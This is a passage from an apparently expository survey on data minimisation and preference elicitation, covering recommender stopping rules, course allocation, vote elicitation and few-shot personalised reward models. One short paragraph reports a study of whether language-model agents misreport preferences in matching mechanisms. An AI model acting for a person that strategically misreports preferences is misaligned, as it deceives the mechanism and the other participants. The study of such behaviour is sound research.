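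Users with long histories could withhold a larger share of them. To keep 99% of EASE's score on Netflix, users with fewer than 88 films had to reveal 78% of their history. Those with 352 to 440 films had to reveal 46%, which was still roughly 160 to 200 films each.

The search needs a user's complete history, so a provider can't use it to decide what data not to collect. For the longest Netflix histories, it also ran the recommender about 61,000 times per user.

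### Deciding when to stop collecting

Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, propose a rule for stopping during collection. The provider collects ratings in batches, retrains its model on samples of different sizes, and fits a curve of prediction error against the number of ratings $x$:

$$f(x)=a_i\,x^{-b_i}.$$

The values of $a_i$ and $b_i$ differ between three phases. At first the model has too little data to predict well, then the error falls steadily, and finally it barely falls at all. The provider stops when the predicted improvement from one more rating is no larger than a threshold $t$:

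$$a_i\,b_i\,x^{-b_i-1}\le t.$$

For example, let $x$ be the number of ratings in hundreds of thousands. Suppose the squared error follows $x^{-0.1}$ up to 300,000 ratings and $0.936\,x^{-0.04}$ after that. The provider has 350,000 ratings and will continue only if the error is falling by more than 0.02 per 100,000 additional ratings. The slope of the later curve is

$$0.936\times 0.04\times 3.5^{-1.04}\approx 0.010,$$

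so the provider stops. If it had extrapolated from the earlier curve, it would have calculated a slope of 0.025 and continued to about 432,000 ratings. The extra 82,000 ratings would have reduced the error by only about 0.007.

Shanmugam and colleagues found the same problem in real data. For 1,500 Google users' ratings of local businesses, the correct stopping point for this threshold was 41% of the available ratings. Their method stopped at 42% on average, while the usual single-curve method stopped at 61%.

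Someone still has to choose the rule's threshold. On data from 5,000 MovieLens users, the correct stopping point was 13% of the ratings for a threshold of 0.05 per 100,000, and 53% for a threshold of 0.005. The researchers suggest asking users how much improvement they would want in return for more data. A provider could then stop collecting ratings when the next one would not bring enough improvement to justify the lost privacy. The researchers treat all ratings as about equally sensitive, but a rating of a film about an illness may reveal more than a rating of *Titanic*.

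The curve also describes only the average user. For about 20% of users in each data set, predictions got worse as the provider collected more data, although small test sets made the individual curves noisy. Choosing the most informative ratings reduced the total needed, but a large share of those ratings came from a few users. These users tended to get better predictions, so some might accept giving more data. Shanmugam and colleagues still recommend collecting ratings at random, partly to spread the burden and partly because random collection makes the curve easier to predict.

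### Learning curves that are still rising

Even with large data sets, there is no clear point at which more data stops helping. Abdou (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data for Recommender Systems*, trained standard recommenders on samples of 100,000 to 100 million interactions from 11 public data sets. In about 75% of cases, the largest sample gave the best ranking score. More data brought no convincing improvement in some cases, such as the music data from Last.fm.

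Abdou compared the curves after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1. A rise from 0.200 to 0.201 then looks as large as one from 0.1 to 0.2, so the rescaled curves show that scores were still improving but not whether they improved enough to matter.

A curve can also rise when each person contributes very little. If 30 million more interactions raised the score by 0.01, a user who supplied 100 of them would add about 0.00000003 on average. A provider could argue that it needs everyone's data to train its model, even though no single user's data makes a noticeable difference. The user's own recommendations could still depend heavily on those 100 interactions, which is why Leysen and colleagues separate data for training a model from data for using it.

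It also matters whether the provider collects less data from each user or data from fewer users. *Optimal Dataset Size for Recommender Systems* (Arabzadeh, 2025) compared the two on seven data sets. Keeping half of every user's training data preserved, on average, about 64% of the ranking score achieved with all the data. Training on the same total amount of data from fewer users gave about 110%, but this figure is probably too high. To keep the test set the same size with fewer users, Arabzadeh tested each of them on about one in six of their interactions instead of one in ten, which gives a top-ten list more chances to include something the user liked.

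### Applying the principle to personalised AI

Withholding data doesn't make the remaining profile anonymous. Biega and colleagues calculated that an attacker would need to know an average of 1.55 of a user's ratings to pick out their profile when profiles held up to 100 ratings. The average rose only to 1.76 when each profile was cut to 15 random ratings, and to 2.00 when it kept its 15 most widely rated films. Still, an attacker who finds a smaller profile learns less from it.

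Regulators have so far said more about which data to collect than about how much recommendation quality a provider must give up. In September 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*. Under these guidelines, a platform should stop collecting data to profile a user while that user has chosen recommendations without profiling. If the user later switches back, the platform will have a gap in their history.

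The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft, suggest that companies scraping the web to train generative AI use precise collection criteria, filters for certain kinds of data and, where possible, synthetic data. These suggestions don't establish how much worse the measures may make a model. Ireland's regulator, the DPC (2026), announced on 4 December that it had been engaging with several global technology companies about AI agents and other personalised tools.

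Researchers have begun to study how little a language model needs to know about a user. *Less Is Personal* (2026) tests whether a record from the user's history helps more than a similarly relevant record from someone else. If the other person's record works just as well, the model needed the information but not the user's personal data. The method adds records only until the profile is good enough.

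*Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026) reports that a model given 5% of the text of a user's past conversations matched one given all of it. A language model generated the users, conversations and questions for this test, so real histories may be harder to shorten. The method selects the text most relevant to each question, so a provider that doesn't know the next question would still have to store the rest.

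## Allocating university courses and choosing winners from partial answers

A recommender can show the same film to any number of people, but a university can give the last seat in a popular course to only one student. The best result for one student therefore depends on what the others want, and a mistake in one student's answers can waste a seat that someone else would have valued more.

Students also value courses in combination. Two courses may cover the same material, or one may make another more useful, so the university needs to know how much a student values a whole bundle. The number of bundles grows exponentially with the number of courses, and 25 courses give about 33.5 million. Even if every student takes exactly five courses, there are 53,130 schedules to choose from with 25 courses and nearly 20 billion at a business school with 300.

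### Course Match and its reporting mistakes

Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation*, start from Course Match, a system used at the Wharton School and Columbia Business School. Each student gives courses a base value from 0 to 100 and can add an adjustment from −200 to 200 for any pair of courses. The value of a schedule is the sum of its base values and adjustments. For example, if a student values finance at 60 and accounting at 50, and enters −30 for the pair because the courses overlap, the two together are worth 80.

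Course Match then gives all students nearly equal budgets of artificial money and searches for prices at which demand roughly matches the available seats. Each student gets the best schedule they can afford, based on the preferences they reported. The system raises the price of any course that is still too full, then lets students buy leftover seats with slightly larger budgets.

Students often fill in the form incompletely and inaccurately. In a lab experiment by Budish and Kessler, they gave values to only half of the 25 courses and entered an average of 1.08 adjustments out of a possible 300. When asked to choose between schedules, they contradicted their own reports about 16% of the time.

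### Asking about schedules a student can afford

Soumalias and colleagues add comparisons to correct these mistakes. Their mechanism has five phases:

1. Every student fills in the Course Match form.
2. The system fits a separate model to each student's report, which predicts that student's utility for any schedule.
3. It calculates provisional prices from these predictions.
4. It asks each willing student to compare pairs of schedules they could afford at those prices, and updates the student's model with the answers.
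5. It recalculates the prices using the updated models and allocates the courses.

The paper illustrates this with a student who can take two of four courses. Courses 1 and 2 cost 0.6 each, courses 3 and 4 cost 0.3 each, and the student's budget is 1.

| | Course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 | Course 4 | Best affordable schedule | Its true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 85 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 1 and 3 | 135 |
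| Student's report | 75 | 77 | 42 | 45 | 2 and 4 | 110 |
| Model after one comparison | 80 | 72 | 42 | 45 | 1 and 4 | 125 |
| Model after two comparisons | 80 | 72 | 47 | 40 | 1 and 3 | 135 |

After two comparisons, the model still has the wrong value for three of the four courses, but it picks the right schedule. Courses 1 and 2 together would be worth 155, but they cost more than the student's budget, so the student gets no question about that pair. If other students wanted those courses less, the prices would fall and the question would become useful.

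Calculating the expected value of every possible question would take too long, because 53,130 schedules form about 1.4 billion pairs. The system instead keeps a list of schedules sorted by the student's answers. It picks the affordable schedule with the highest predicted utility that isn't yet on the list. The student compares it with the middle schedule on the list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and keeps halving the list until the new schedule has a place. If the list has seven schedules, three answers show how the new one compares with all of them. After 25 questions the student has sorted at least ten schedules, so the system knows their preference in 45 pairs. But one wrong answer can put a schedule in the wrong half of the list and produce several false comparisons.

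The mechanism models each student separately, although using similarities between students might reduce the number of questions. Soumalias and colleagues considered a single model for everyone but rejected it because one student's answers could then change the system's estimate of what another student wants. Students would also have a reason to answer late, after other people's answers had improved the model. With separate models, a student can affect others only through prices, which one person barely changes in a large university.

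### Gains for the average and the worst-off student

The researchers simulated 100 students who each wanted five of 25 courses. The courses had 625 seats in total, and nine courses were especially popular. The table shows utility as a percentage of the average under the full-information benchmark, which is the result Course Match would reach if it had every student's true preferences.

| Method | Average student | Worst-off student |
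|---|---|---|
| Full information | 100.0 | 73.1 |
| Course Match, no reporting mistakes | 98.8 | 72.7 |
| Course Match | 79.3 | 41.5 |
| With 1 comparison | 80.1 | 42.6 |
| With 5 comparisons | 85.2 | 49.0 |
| With 10 comparisons | 87.6 | 52.2 |
| With 20 comparisons | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| With 10 random comparisons | 79.9 | 42.2 |
| Letting students pick in random order | 76.5 | 30.3 |

Ten comparisons raise average utility by 10.5% and the worst-off student's utility by 25.8%. This closes 40% of the gap to full information for the average student and 34% for the worst-off. Ten more comparisons raise those shares to 53% and 43%. Full information would still leave the worst-off student well below the average, because it doesn't create more seats in popular courses.

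The choice of comparisons matters most for the worst-off student. A simpler method, which always compares a new schedule with the student's favourite so far, gives an average of 86.7 after ten questions, nearly as high as the sorted list. But the worst-off student gets 46.3, compared with 52.2 under the sorted list.

All of these results come from simulated students. Soumalias and colleagues generated the preferences, adjusted the reporting mistakes to resemble those in the lab experiment, and assumed that students answer every comparison correctly. In the main setting, the simulated students' choices matched their reports 81% of the time, compared with 84% for the real students, so the comparisons had slightly more mistakes to correct. With six popular courses, the match was closer and the benefit smaller. A student who was the only one to answer ten comparisons gained 9.6% on average, compared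 with 14.5% in the main setting. About 10% of students in the main setting, and 17% with six popular courses, would have preferred the schedule they got without the comparisons.

### Letting a language model answer for the student

In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) have a language model answer the comparisons for the student. The student still fills in the form, but then only writes a description of what they want, which can include wishes the form has no place for, such as keeping one day free or having laboratory sessions in the morning. The language model reads the description and answers about 300 comparisons.

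Llama 3.1 8B, the small model in the main experiment, answered only about 72% of the comparisons correctly. The researchers therefore trained each student's utility model with a method that tolerates wrong answers. They also kept ten versions of each model and used the differences between their predictions to choose informative comparisons.

The language model's answers raised the value of a student's schedule by an average of 19.3% over the form alone. In the same simulation, 20 error-free answers from the student raised it by 14.2%. Despite the average gain, 26% of the simulated students ended up with a worse schedule than the form would have given them.

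The gain depended little on which language model the researchers used. It was 21.7% when ChatGPT answered the comparisons and 20.7% when ChatGPT also wrote the descriptions, and these differences are well within the margin of error. The instructions mattered much more. The researchers had told the model to list each schedule's courses, useful combinations and overlaps before choosing, and without these steps Llama's accuracy fell to about 60% and the gain to a statistically insignificant 3.3%.

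To test the effect of accuracy separately, the researchers replaced the language model with a program that made random mistakes at a fixed rate:

| Correct answers | 70% | 65% | 60% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in schedule value | +26.5% | +18.0% | +4.3% | −14.2% |

Random mistakes seem to do less harm than a language model's mistakes. The program gained 26.5% with 70% accuracy, while Llama gained 19.3% even though its accuracy was slightly higher. This is probably because a language model repeats the same kinds of error, such as misjudging numerical trade-offs, and these don't cancel out over many questions.

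The loss at 55% also shows the limits of the paper's theoretical guarantee. Soumalias and colleagues prove that the student's true preferences minimise the training error as long as more than half of the answers are correct. But the proof assumes that mistakes are random and doesn't establish how many answers are enough. With a few hundred answers barely better than guesses, the system can make a partly correct report worse.

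The biggest weakness of the experiment is that a language model wrote the descriptions from the simulated students' true preferences, with instructions to include every useful combination and overlap. Yet the same simulated students had forgotten half of their course values when filling in the form, and real students would probably leave things out of their descriptions too. With a requested length of about 180 words, the gain fell to 10.4%, and with about 80 words it was 6.5% and no longer statistically significant.

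The researchers also gave every course unlimited seats, so students weren't competing for places. The 19.3% therefore measures how much better the system captures one student's preferences, and part of that gain might disappear if seats were limited and many students wanted the same courses.

*Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) also uses language models to reduce the number of questions in auctions where people bid on bundles of items. Its best design reached approximately efficient outcomes with a fifth of the queries that classical methods needed.

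A language model acting for someone might also misreport their preferences to get a better result. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) found that language models reported preferences truthfully much more often than people did in comparable experiments. But one mechanism in which lying never helps didn't always produce more truthful reports from the models than another in which lying sometimes can help, so the models' truthfulness didn't depend only on the incentives.

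### Written descriptions from real people

*AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs* (Rusak, Manning and Horton, 2025) tested written descriptions with 781 workers on Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each worker described the tasks they liked and disliked, ranked 50 tasks, and chose one to apply for. A language model then used the standard gamble to estimate the worker's utility for each task, with the worker's favourite and least favourite tasks as the lottery's two outcomes.

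The rankings confirmed that people don't fully report long lists of preferences. The tasks began in random order, and fully sorting 50 of them takes about 39 moves on average. The workers' final lists were only about 19 moves from the starting order. The workers had mostly arranged their favourites and left the rest where they were. MBA students ranking 31 projects also sorted too little, although the ranking determined what they would work on for a semester.

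The researchers allocated the tasks in three ways, with only one worker per task. In the first, workers picked in random order according to their own rankings. In the second, they got the task they had applied for unless someone else won it in a random draw. In the third, they used equal artificial budgets to buy chances of getting tasks, based on the language model's utilities. Two days later, 704 workers returned and chose between their assigned tasks without knowing which method each came from.

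When few workers wanted the same tasks, about 45% chose the task they had applied for, about 35% chose the one based on their ranking, and the fewest chose the one based on the language model's utilities. When many wanted the same tasks, the share choosing the language model's option rose substantially, but workers most often chose the task based on their ranking. The experiment supports using written descriptions when competition is strong, but doesn't show that they work better than an incomplete ranking. It also can't separate the quality of the utilities from that of the allocation method, because the researchers never used the same method with both kinds of preference data.

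### Proving who won a vote

In a vote, everyone gets the same result, so the provider may be able to stop asking before it knows most people's preferences. This could save many questions on deliberation platforms such as Polis, where participants may propose thousands of statements. *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions* (Shah and Yu, 2026) studies next-best queries, in which each voter reveals their ranking one place at a time, starting with their favourite. Its algorithm can ask some voters for more places than others, and stops when the remaining answers can't change the winner.

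Their benchmark is the smallest number of answers that would have proved the result, chosen by someone who already knew every ranking. If $A(I)$ is the number of answers the algorithm collects in election $I$, and $\text{OPT}(I)$ is that smallest number, the algorithm's competitive ratio is

$$\sup_{I}\ \frac{A(I)}{\text{OPT}(I)},$$

the highest ratio that any election can produce.

Under plurality voting, the option with the most first places wins. If 51 of 100 voters put option A first, those 51 answers are enough to prove that A has won. But an algorithm has to ask nearly everyone if the first 50 voters it asks choose A and the next 49 choose B. Fewer than 50 answers can never settle the result, because all the remaining voters might prefer the same rival. Asking all voters for their favourite therefore never takes more than twice the minimum number of answers, and Shah and Yu prove that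 no algorithm can guarantee a lower ratio.

The ratio depends on the voting rule and often on the number of options, $m$:

| Voting rule | Who wins | Competitive ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The option with the most first places | 2, the best possible |
| $k$-approval, for $k$ from 2 to $m-1$ | The option in the most voters' top $k$ | $k$, the best possible |
| Borda count | The highest total, with $m-1$ points for first place and 0 for last | At most $20\sqrt{m}$ for $m \ge 5$; no algorithm can guarantee less than 3 |
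| Any Condorcet rule | An option that beats every other one head to head, if there is one | Grows in proportion to $m$ |

For the Borda count, asking every voter for their first choice, then every voter for their second, and so on can waste many questions. Suppose there are 20 options and 101 voters. Fifty voters rank A first and B second, 50 rank B first and A second, and the last voter ranks A second to last and B last. Asking in rounds would take 1,919 answers to establish that A wins. But after two rounds, only A and B can still win, and the first 100 voters have already said where they rank both. An algorithm that stops asking those voters needs only about 220 answers.

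Shah and Yu prove that this pruning method's ratio grows no faster than $m^{2/3}$. A different algorithm, which tests options against a series of score thresholds, achieves the ratio of $20\sqrt{m}$ in the table. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol derived this improvement from an earlier version of the paper. The guarantee is mainly of theoretical interest for elections with 400 or fewer options, because asking every voter for a full ranking already guarantees a ratio of at most $m$, which is no higher than $20\sqrt{m}$ in those elections.

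Condorcet rules are harder because the algorithm can't identify in advance which voters will decide a close contest. In the paper's example, A and C each beat every other option, and almost half of the voters rank both at the bottom. Two of those voters prefer A to C, which is just enough for A to win. Someone who knew the rankings could question those two and skip the rest of the group. With 1,000 voters and 20 options, 613 answers chosen this way would be enough, but any algorithm that starts without the rankings might have to collect at least 9,424.

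Real elections were much easier than these worst cases. Shah and Yu tested the pruning method on more than 7,000 sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public collection of preference data. The median ratio was typically close to 2 and didn't clearly rise with the number of options.

### Measuring cost instead of quality

An algorithm with a competitive ratio of 2 asks at most twice as many questions as necessary, and it always finds the correct winner under the chosen rule. The approximation ratios in earlier cases instead describe how much worse the result can be when the provider has limited information.

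A low competitive ratio doesn't guarantee a short questionnaire. If an election is so close that even the shortest proof of who won needs 95% of all the answers, an algorithm that asks every voter everything has a ratio of about 1.05. With the course mechanism, by contrast, students can stop after ten questions, but they may not get the schedule they would have received with full information.

As with pooled comparisons, the correct winner may not be the option with the highest average utility. If 60 of 100 voters slightly prefer A and the other 40 strongly prefer B, 51 answers can prove that A wins a plurality vote, although B may be better on average. Asking the remaining voters wouldn't reveal this, because rankings don't record how strong a preference is.

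## Fitting a language model's reward to one person from a few comparisons

Training a reward model for one person usually takes thousands of that person's comparisons, far more than a user will supply. Recommenders avoid a similar problem with low-rank tables of users and items, but a chatbot has no fixed list of items because every prompt can produce new responses.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) replaces the table's items with shared functions that can score any text, so a new user's comparisons only have to determine that user's weight on each function.

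### A shared basis and a short list of weights

LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling, starts from an existing reward model. This model turns a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into an embedding $e(x,y)$, a list of 4,096 numbers that describes the text. If a user is choosing between responses $y^+$ and $y^-$, the probability that they prefer $y^+$ is

$$\sigma(\Delta^{T} V w),\qquad \Delta = e(x,y^+)-e(x,y^-).$$

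- $\Delta$ lists the 4,096 differences between the two embeddings.
- $V$ is the shared basis, a table with 4,096 rows and $K$ columns. Each column converts the differences into a single number, which is how far $y^+$ is ahead of $y^-$ on one basis function.
- $w$ contains the user's $K$ weights. In LoRe they can't be negative, and they add up to 1.
- $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the weighted total into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

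The developer learns $V$ together with the weights of many early users by finding the values that make those users' choices most probable. When a new user arrives, the developer keeps $V$ fixed and fits only $w$. With eight basis functions, the new user's answers have to determine seven numbers instead of 4,096, because the eighth weight follows from the other seven.

Suppose there are two basis functions, one for detail and one for warmth. (The functions LoRe learns have no such labels.) Response A scores 2 higher than response B on detail and 1 lower on warmth, so $\Delta^T V = (2, -1)$. For a user with weights of 0.8 on detail and 0.2 on warmth, the reward difference is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.4, and the user picks A with 80% probability. If the weights are swapped, the difference is −0.4 and the probability is 40%.

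Now suppose a new user compares three pairs, and the developer refits the weights after each answer:

| Answer | Chosen response's lead on detail | Chosen response's lead on warmth | Fitted weight on detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | −2 | 0.71 |

After one answer, the best fit is a user who cares only about detail. The second answer is equally strong evidence in the opposite direction, and the third moves the estimate back toward detail. The final estimate has a standard error of about 0.36, so three answers have barely narrowed down a weight that lies between 0 and 1. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 40 such answers.

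A rough estimate may still be good enough. Anyone whose weight on detail is above one third should get A rather than B, so the developer is right to give this user A whether the true weight is 0.4 or 0.95.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) criticise LoRe for fitting each user's weights in isolation and for giving a single estimate with no measure of its reliability. Their method represents a user as a range of possible tastes, which narrows as the user answers more comparisons. It predicted choices more accurately than LoRe on all three data sets they used.

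During training, the method also moves a prediction towards 50% when the user's weights are spread over basis functions that disagree about the pair. For the user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the 80% chance of choosing A becomes 75%. This treats mixed tastes as if they were uncertain, because the adjustment would be the same even if a thousand comparisons had confirmed those weights.

### LoRe's results and a formatting error

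Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with a pooled model on three data sets. The table shows how often each model predicted the choices of users who were not in the training set.

| Data | New users | Pairs from each | Pooled model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse setting | 1,000 simulated users | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 20 paid annotators | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
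| PRISM, conversations with 21 language models | 643 people from many countries | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The PersonalLLM test suited LoRe. Each simulated user's preferences were a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes. Each pair also consisted of the user's best and worst responses out of eight, so close choices were rare.

On the Reddit summaries, LoRe's lead fell from 6.2 percentage points when each early user had compared 100 pairs to 2.4 points when each had compared 150, mainly because the pooled model improved.

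The most impressive of these results, a gain of ten points from four comparisons per person on PRISM, is unreliable. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found a bug in the code that Bose and colleagues had released. The code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, with brackets and quotation marks around it, so a model could identify the preferred response from its punctuation. In their rerun, fixing the bug lowered LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to 59%, no better than the reward model it had started from. They report, citing correspondence with LoRe's developers, that the bug had affected the published accuracies, but it is unclear whether it affected all three data sets.

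PRISM also has little data from which to learn a basis. Even with two columns, $V$ has 8,192 entries, while the early users supplied about 2,500 pairs. A model with so many adjustable numbers can memorise its training pairs. In a corrected test on 200 users from Community Alignment, a collection of preferences from five countries, LoRe got 99.5% of the training pairs right but only 61% of new ones, compared with 64% for the original reward model.

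### Separating common preferences from individual ones

Eldagla and colleagues split each user's weights into two parts:

$$w_u = \bar w + \delta_u.$$

The population part $\bar w$ is the same for everyone, and $\delta_u$ describes how user $u$ differs from it. Training penalises large values of each part separately, which discourages memorisation. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero gives a pooled model, so the difference in accuracy between the two models measures how much the individual parts contribute.

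The weights can also be negative, so one basis function can represent both a user who likes humour and one who dislikes it, whereas LoRe needs two. In a simulation with such opposing tastes, this method reached 89% accuracy with one function, while LoRe reached 51% with one and 89% with two.

On Community Alignment, the new method was about 3 points more accurate than the original reward model, but the entire gain came from $\bar w$. Removing the user-specific parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The result was similar among users who had each compared at least 200 pairs.

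The researchers then fitted the model to 140 users and tried to adapt it to 60 new ones. Without any answers from the new users, the population weights predicted 66.6% of their choices.

| Pairs from each new user | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after adapting | 65.4% | 65.5% | 66.3% | 66.1% |

Adapting to the individual never improved predictions. With five or ten pairs it seems to have made them slightly worse, although the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. A provider using this model would do better to give new users the population's weights than to fit individual weights to a few answers.

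To check that their method could find individual preferences if they existed, the researchers created 60 artificial users, many of whom wanted opposite things. A single set of weights predicted 52% of these users' choices, while each user's own weights predicted 91%. The researchers also planted opposing preferences in the PRISM data, with 15 pairs per user, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

Fifteen pairs are therefore enough to detect a strong preference that divides users into two groups. Real tastes may be weaker, or may depend on the topic in ways one fixed list of weights can't represent, and Eldagla and colleagues accept that their method could miss such preferences. But their result undermines the assumption that if people disagree in a data set, they must have stable individual tastes that a model can learn.

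### How quickly the error falls

Suppose a person's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features, and the pairs they compare differ on all of them. After $n$ answers, the squared error in each weight is roughly proportional to $1/n$. Adding up the errors of all $d$ weights gives a total of order

$$\frac{d}{n}.$$

If only $k$ of the weights differ from zero, the achievable error is of order

$$\frac{k\log d}{n}.$$

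The logarithm comes from having to find out which features matter. When the basis of $K$ functions is known, this search is unnecessary, and the error is of order $K/n$.

With 4,096 features and $k = K = 8$, these formulas give 4,096/$n$, 67/$n$ and 8/$n$. Ignoring constants, eight answers from someone whose tastes fit the known basis give the same error as 67 answers when the provider knows only that eight features matter, or 4,096 when it knows nothing. But even the best rate offers little for very short questionnaires. With four answers and eight basis functions, $K/n$ is 2, but the squares of LoRe's weights add up to at most 1, so the provider could get a smaller error by guessing the weights.

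The rate $K/n$ also requires the developer to have learned the basis correctly, which depends on how much its early users differ. If every early user gave detail and warmth equal weight, the developer could learn only the sum of the two basis functions from their choices. It couldn't separate the functions however many comparisons it collected, so it couldn't serve a new user who cared only about detail.

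Small differences between users are enough in principle, but learning from them is inefficient. Suppose half of the early users have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the other half have 0.4 and 0.6. If $a$ and $b$ are the two groups' reward functions, the basis function for detail is $3a-2b$. This magnifies the errors in $a$ and $b$, making the squared error 9 + 4 = 13 times as large as if one group had cared only about detail. Kang's 2026 theorem shows that a model can learn at the best possible rate if and only if the users' weights cover every relevant direction.

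### Four other ways to use a few answers

Other methods get more from each answer by choosing the questions, or take the shared structure from somewhere else:

- Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use almost the same model as LoRe but choose which pairs the user compares.
- In Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *CoPL*, a new user inherits the tastes of earlier users who liked the same responses.
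- A fixed questionnaire and 20 features with plain names are the basis of the method by Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025), in *FaST*.
- Instead of fitting weights, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, train a language model on simulated people until it can read a user's comparisons and write a suitable response.

Some papers report accuracy, and others report a win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the personalised response to an ordinary one. A win rate of 50% means personalisation made no difference.

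| Method | Users | Answers from each | Result | Source of the judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Simulated, with two traits each | 5, 10 or 20 | Win rate of 77%, 83% or 85% | Language model |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 28 volunteers | 15 | Win rate of 67% | The volunteers |
| Choi and colleagues | Simulated, in two groups | 8 | 63.9% accuracy (pooled model 62.8%) | Simulated choices |
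| Choi and colleagues | Simulated, in four groups | 16 | 61.6% accuracy (pooled model 55.7%) | Simulated choices |
| Thonet and colleagues | 10 fantasy characters | 64 | 69.4% accuracy (chance 33.3%) | Language model |
| Thonet and colleagues | 8 simulated readers | 50 | 75.3% accuracy (chance 25%) | Language model |
| Singh and colleagues | Simulated readers of reviews | 4 or 8 | Win rate of 78% or 80% | Language model |
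| Singh and colleagues | 50 people | A few | Win rate of 68% | The participants |

### Choosing which responses to compare

Shenfeld and colleagues choose the pair whose reward difference is most uncertain. If $\varphi=V^T\Delta$ lists how far one response is ahead of the other on each basis function, they look for the pair that maximises

$$\sqrt{\varphi^{T}H^{-1}\varphi},\qquad H=\sum_{s} p_s(1-p_s)\,\varphi_s\varphi_s^{T}+\beta I.$$

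The sum runs over the pairs the user has already compared, $p_s$ is the predicted probability of one of the two possible answers, and $\beta$ is a small constant. $H$ is large in directions that earlier questions covered well.

The three questions in the detail-and-warmth example all set one quality against the other, so the answers show which quality matters more to the user but very little about how much the user cares about both together. This makes no difference in LoRe, where the weights must add up to 1. Shenfeld and colleagues don't require this, so in their method the user would next compare a response that is better on both qualities with one that is worse on both. A language model writes both responses specifically for this comparison. In their simulations, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

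This rule tries to learn all of a user's weights. A provider that only has to pick the user's favourite of $M$ candidate responses can stop much sooner. Without any shared structure, it needs at least $M-1$ comparisons, because each one can eliminate only one candidate. With two known basis functions and weights that add up to 1, the weight on detail lies between 0 and 1, and each candidate is the user's favourite on at most one interval of that range. Comparing the two candidates on either side of the middle boundary rules out about half of the intervals. The provider therefore needs at most $\lceil \log_2 M \rceil$ comparisons, which for 16 candidates is 4 instead of 15.

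The provider may need more questions if there are more basis functions. It always needs at least $\log_2 M$ questions if any of the $M$ candidates could be the favourite. Singh and colleagues similarly note that $N$ answers can distinguish at most $2^N$ kinds of user.

Many more answers are needed when the user answers inconsistently. If two responses differ by 1 unit of reward, the user picks the better one 73% of the time, and a majority vote takes 11 independent answers to be right 95% of the time. Four such decisions would take 44 answers. Halving the difference in reward roughly quadruples the number of answers needed, although a mistake then also loses the user less reward.

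The study with volunteers gives some evidence that the method works for people. Each volunteer compared 15 pairs so that the system could learn their weights, then chose between GPT-4o's answer and a personalised version of it for 15 other prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the personalised version's win rate runs from 57% to 77%. But the researchers didn't test versions personalised for somebody else. If most volunteers liked, say, more elaborate answers, answers rewritten in that style for everyone could have won too.

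To learn the basis, this method also needs different people to judge the same pairs. Few public data sets have such overlap, so the researchers used a basis learned from simulated users, even in the study with volunteers.

### Learning from users with similar answers

Choi and colleagues' method needs less overlap between the pairs of responses that users judge. They simulated 10,000 users, who each judged 8 or 16 of about 26,000 pairs. With eight answers per user, only about three users judge each pair, so two users rarely judge the same pair. The method therefore uses indirect links between users. If Ann and Ben like the same response, and Ben and Carol like another, Ann's answers can help predict Carol's. The method builds a new user's profile by averaging the profiles of earlier users linked to them, with more weight on those whose predicted preferences match the new user's answers.

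The benchmark was a separate reward model for each group, trained using known group membership and every user's answer to every pair. With two groups and eight answers, the method closed 60% of the gap between the pooled model and this benchmark. With a larger language model, the benchmark improved more than the method did, and the share fell to 36%. With four groups and 16 answers, the method slightly outperformed the benchmark, so the benchmark isn't the best possible result.

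With two groups, the pooled model was right about 75% of the time on pairs where both groups wanted the same response, but only 50% of the time where they disagreed, which is no better than chance. Overall accuracy can therefore make a model look successful even if it has learned nothing about individuals, because it includes pairs on which everyone agrees.

The experiment also suggests that the main difficulty was judging unfamiliar text, rather than learning each user's preferences. The network of links was 85% to 90% accurate at predicting how users would have answered the pairs they skipped, but other users had already judged the responses in those pairs. The reward model, which has to judge unfamiliar text, was only about 62% to 64% accurate. Choi and colleagues suspect that their small language models missed subtle differences in style, which asking users more questions wouldn't fix.

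### Features with names

Thonet and colleagues fit a user's reward without other users' answers. They show GPT-4o the whole questionnaire and ask it to name the features on which the responses differ, such as how humorous an explanation is. A smaller language model then scores every response on each feature from 1 to 5. The user's answers determine only 20 weights, and the user's data can stay on their device.

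Given the same answers, this method predicted choices better than a full reward model trained for each user, which scored at most 63.9% for the fantasy characters and 72.0% for the readers. Fitting the weights for all eight readers took 7 seconds on an ordinary processor, while training the full models took 50 minutes on a specialised one. For the readers, the method stayed accurate with as few as 16 answers.

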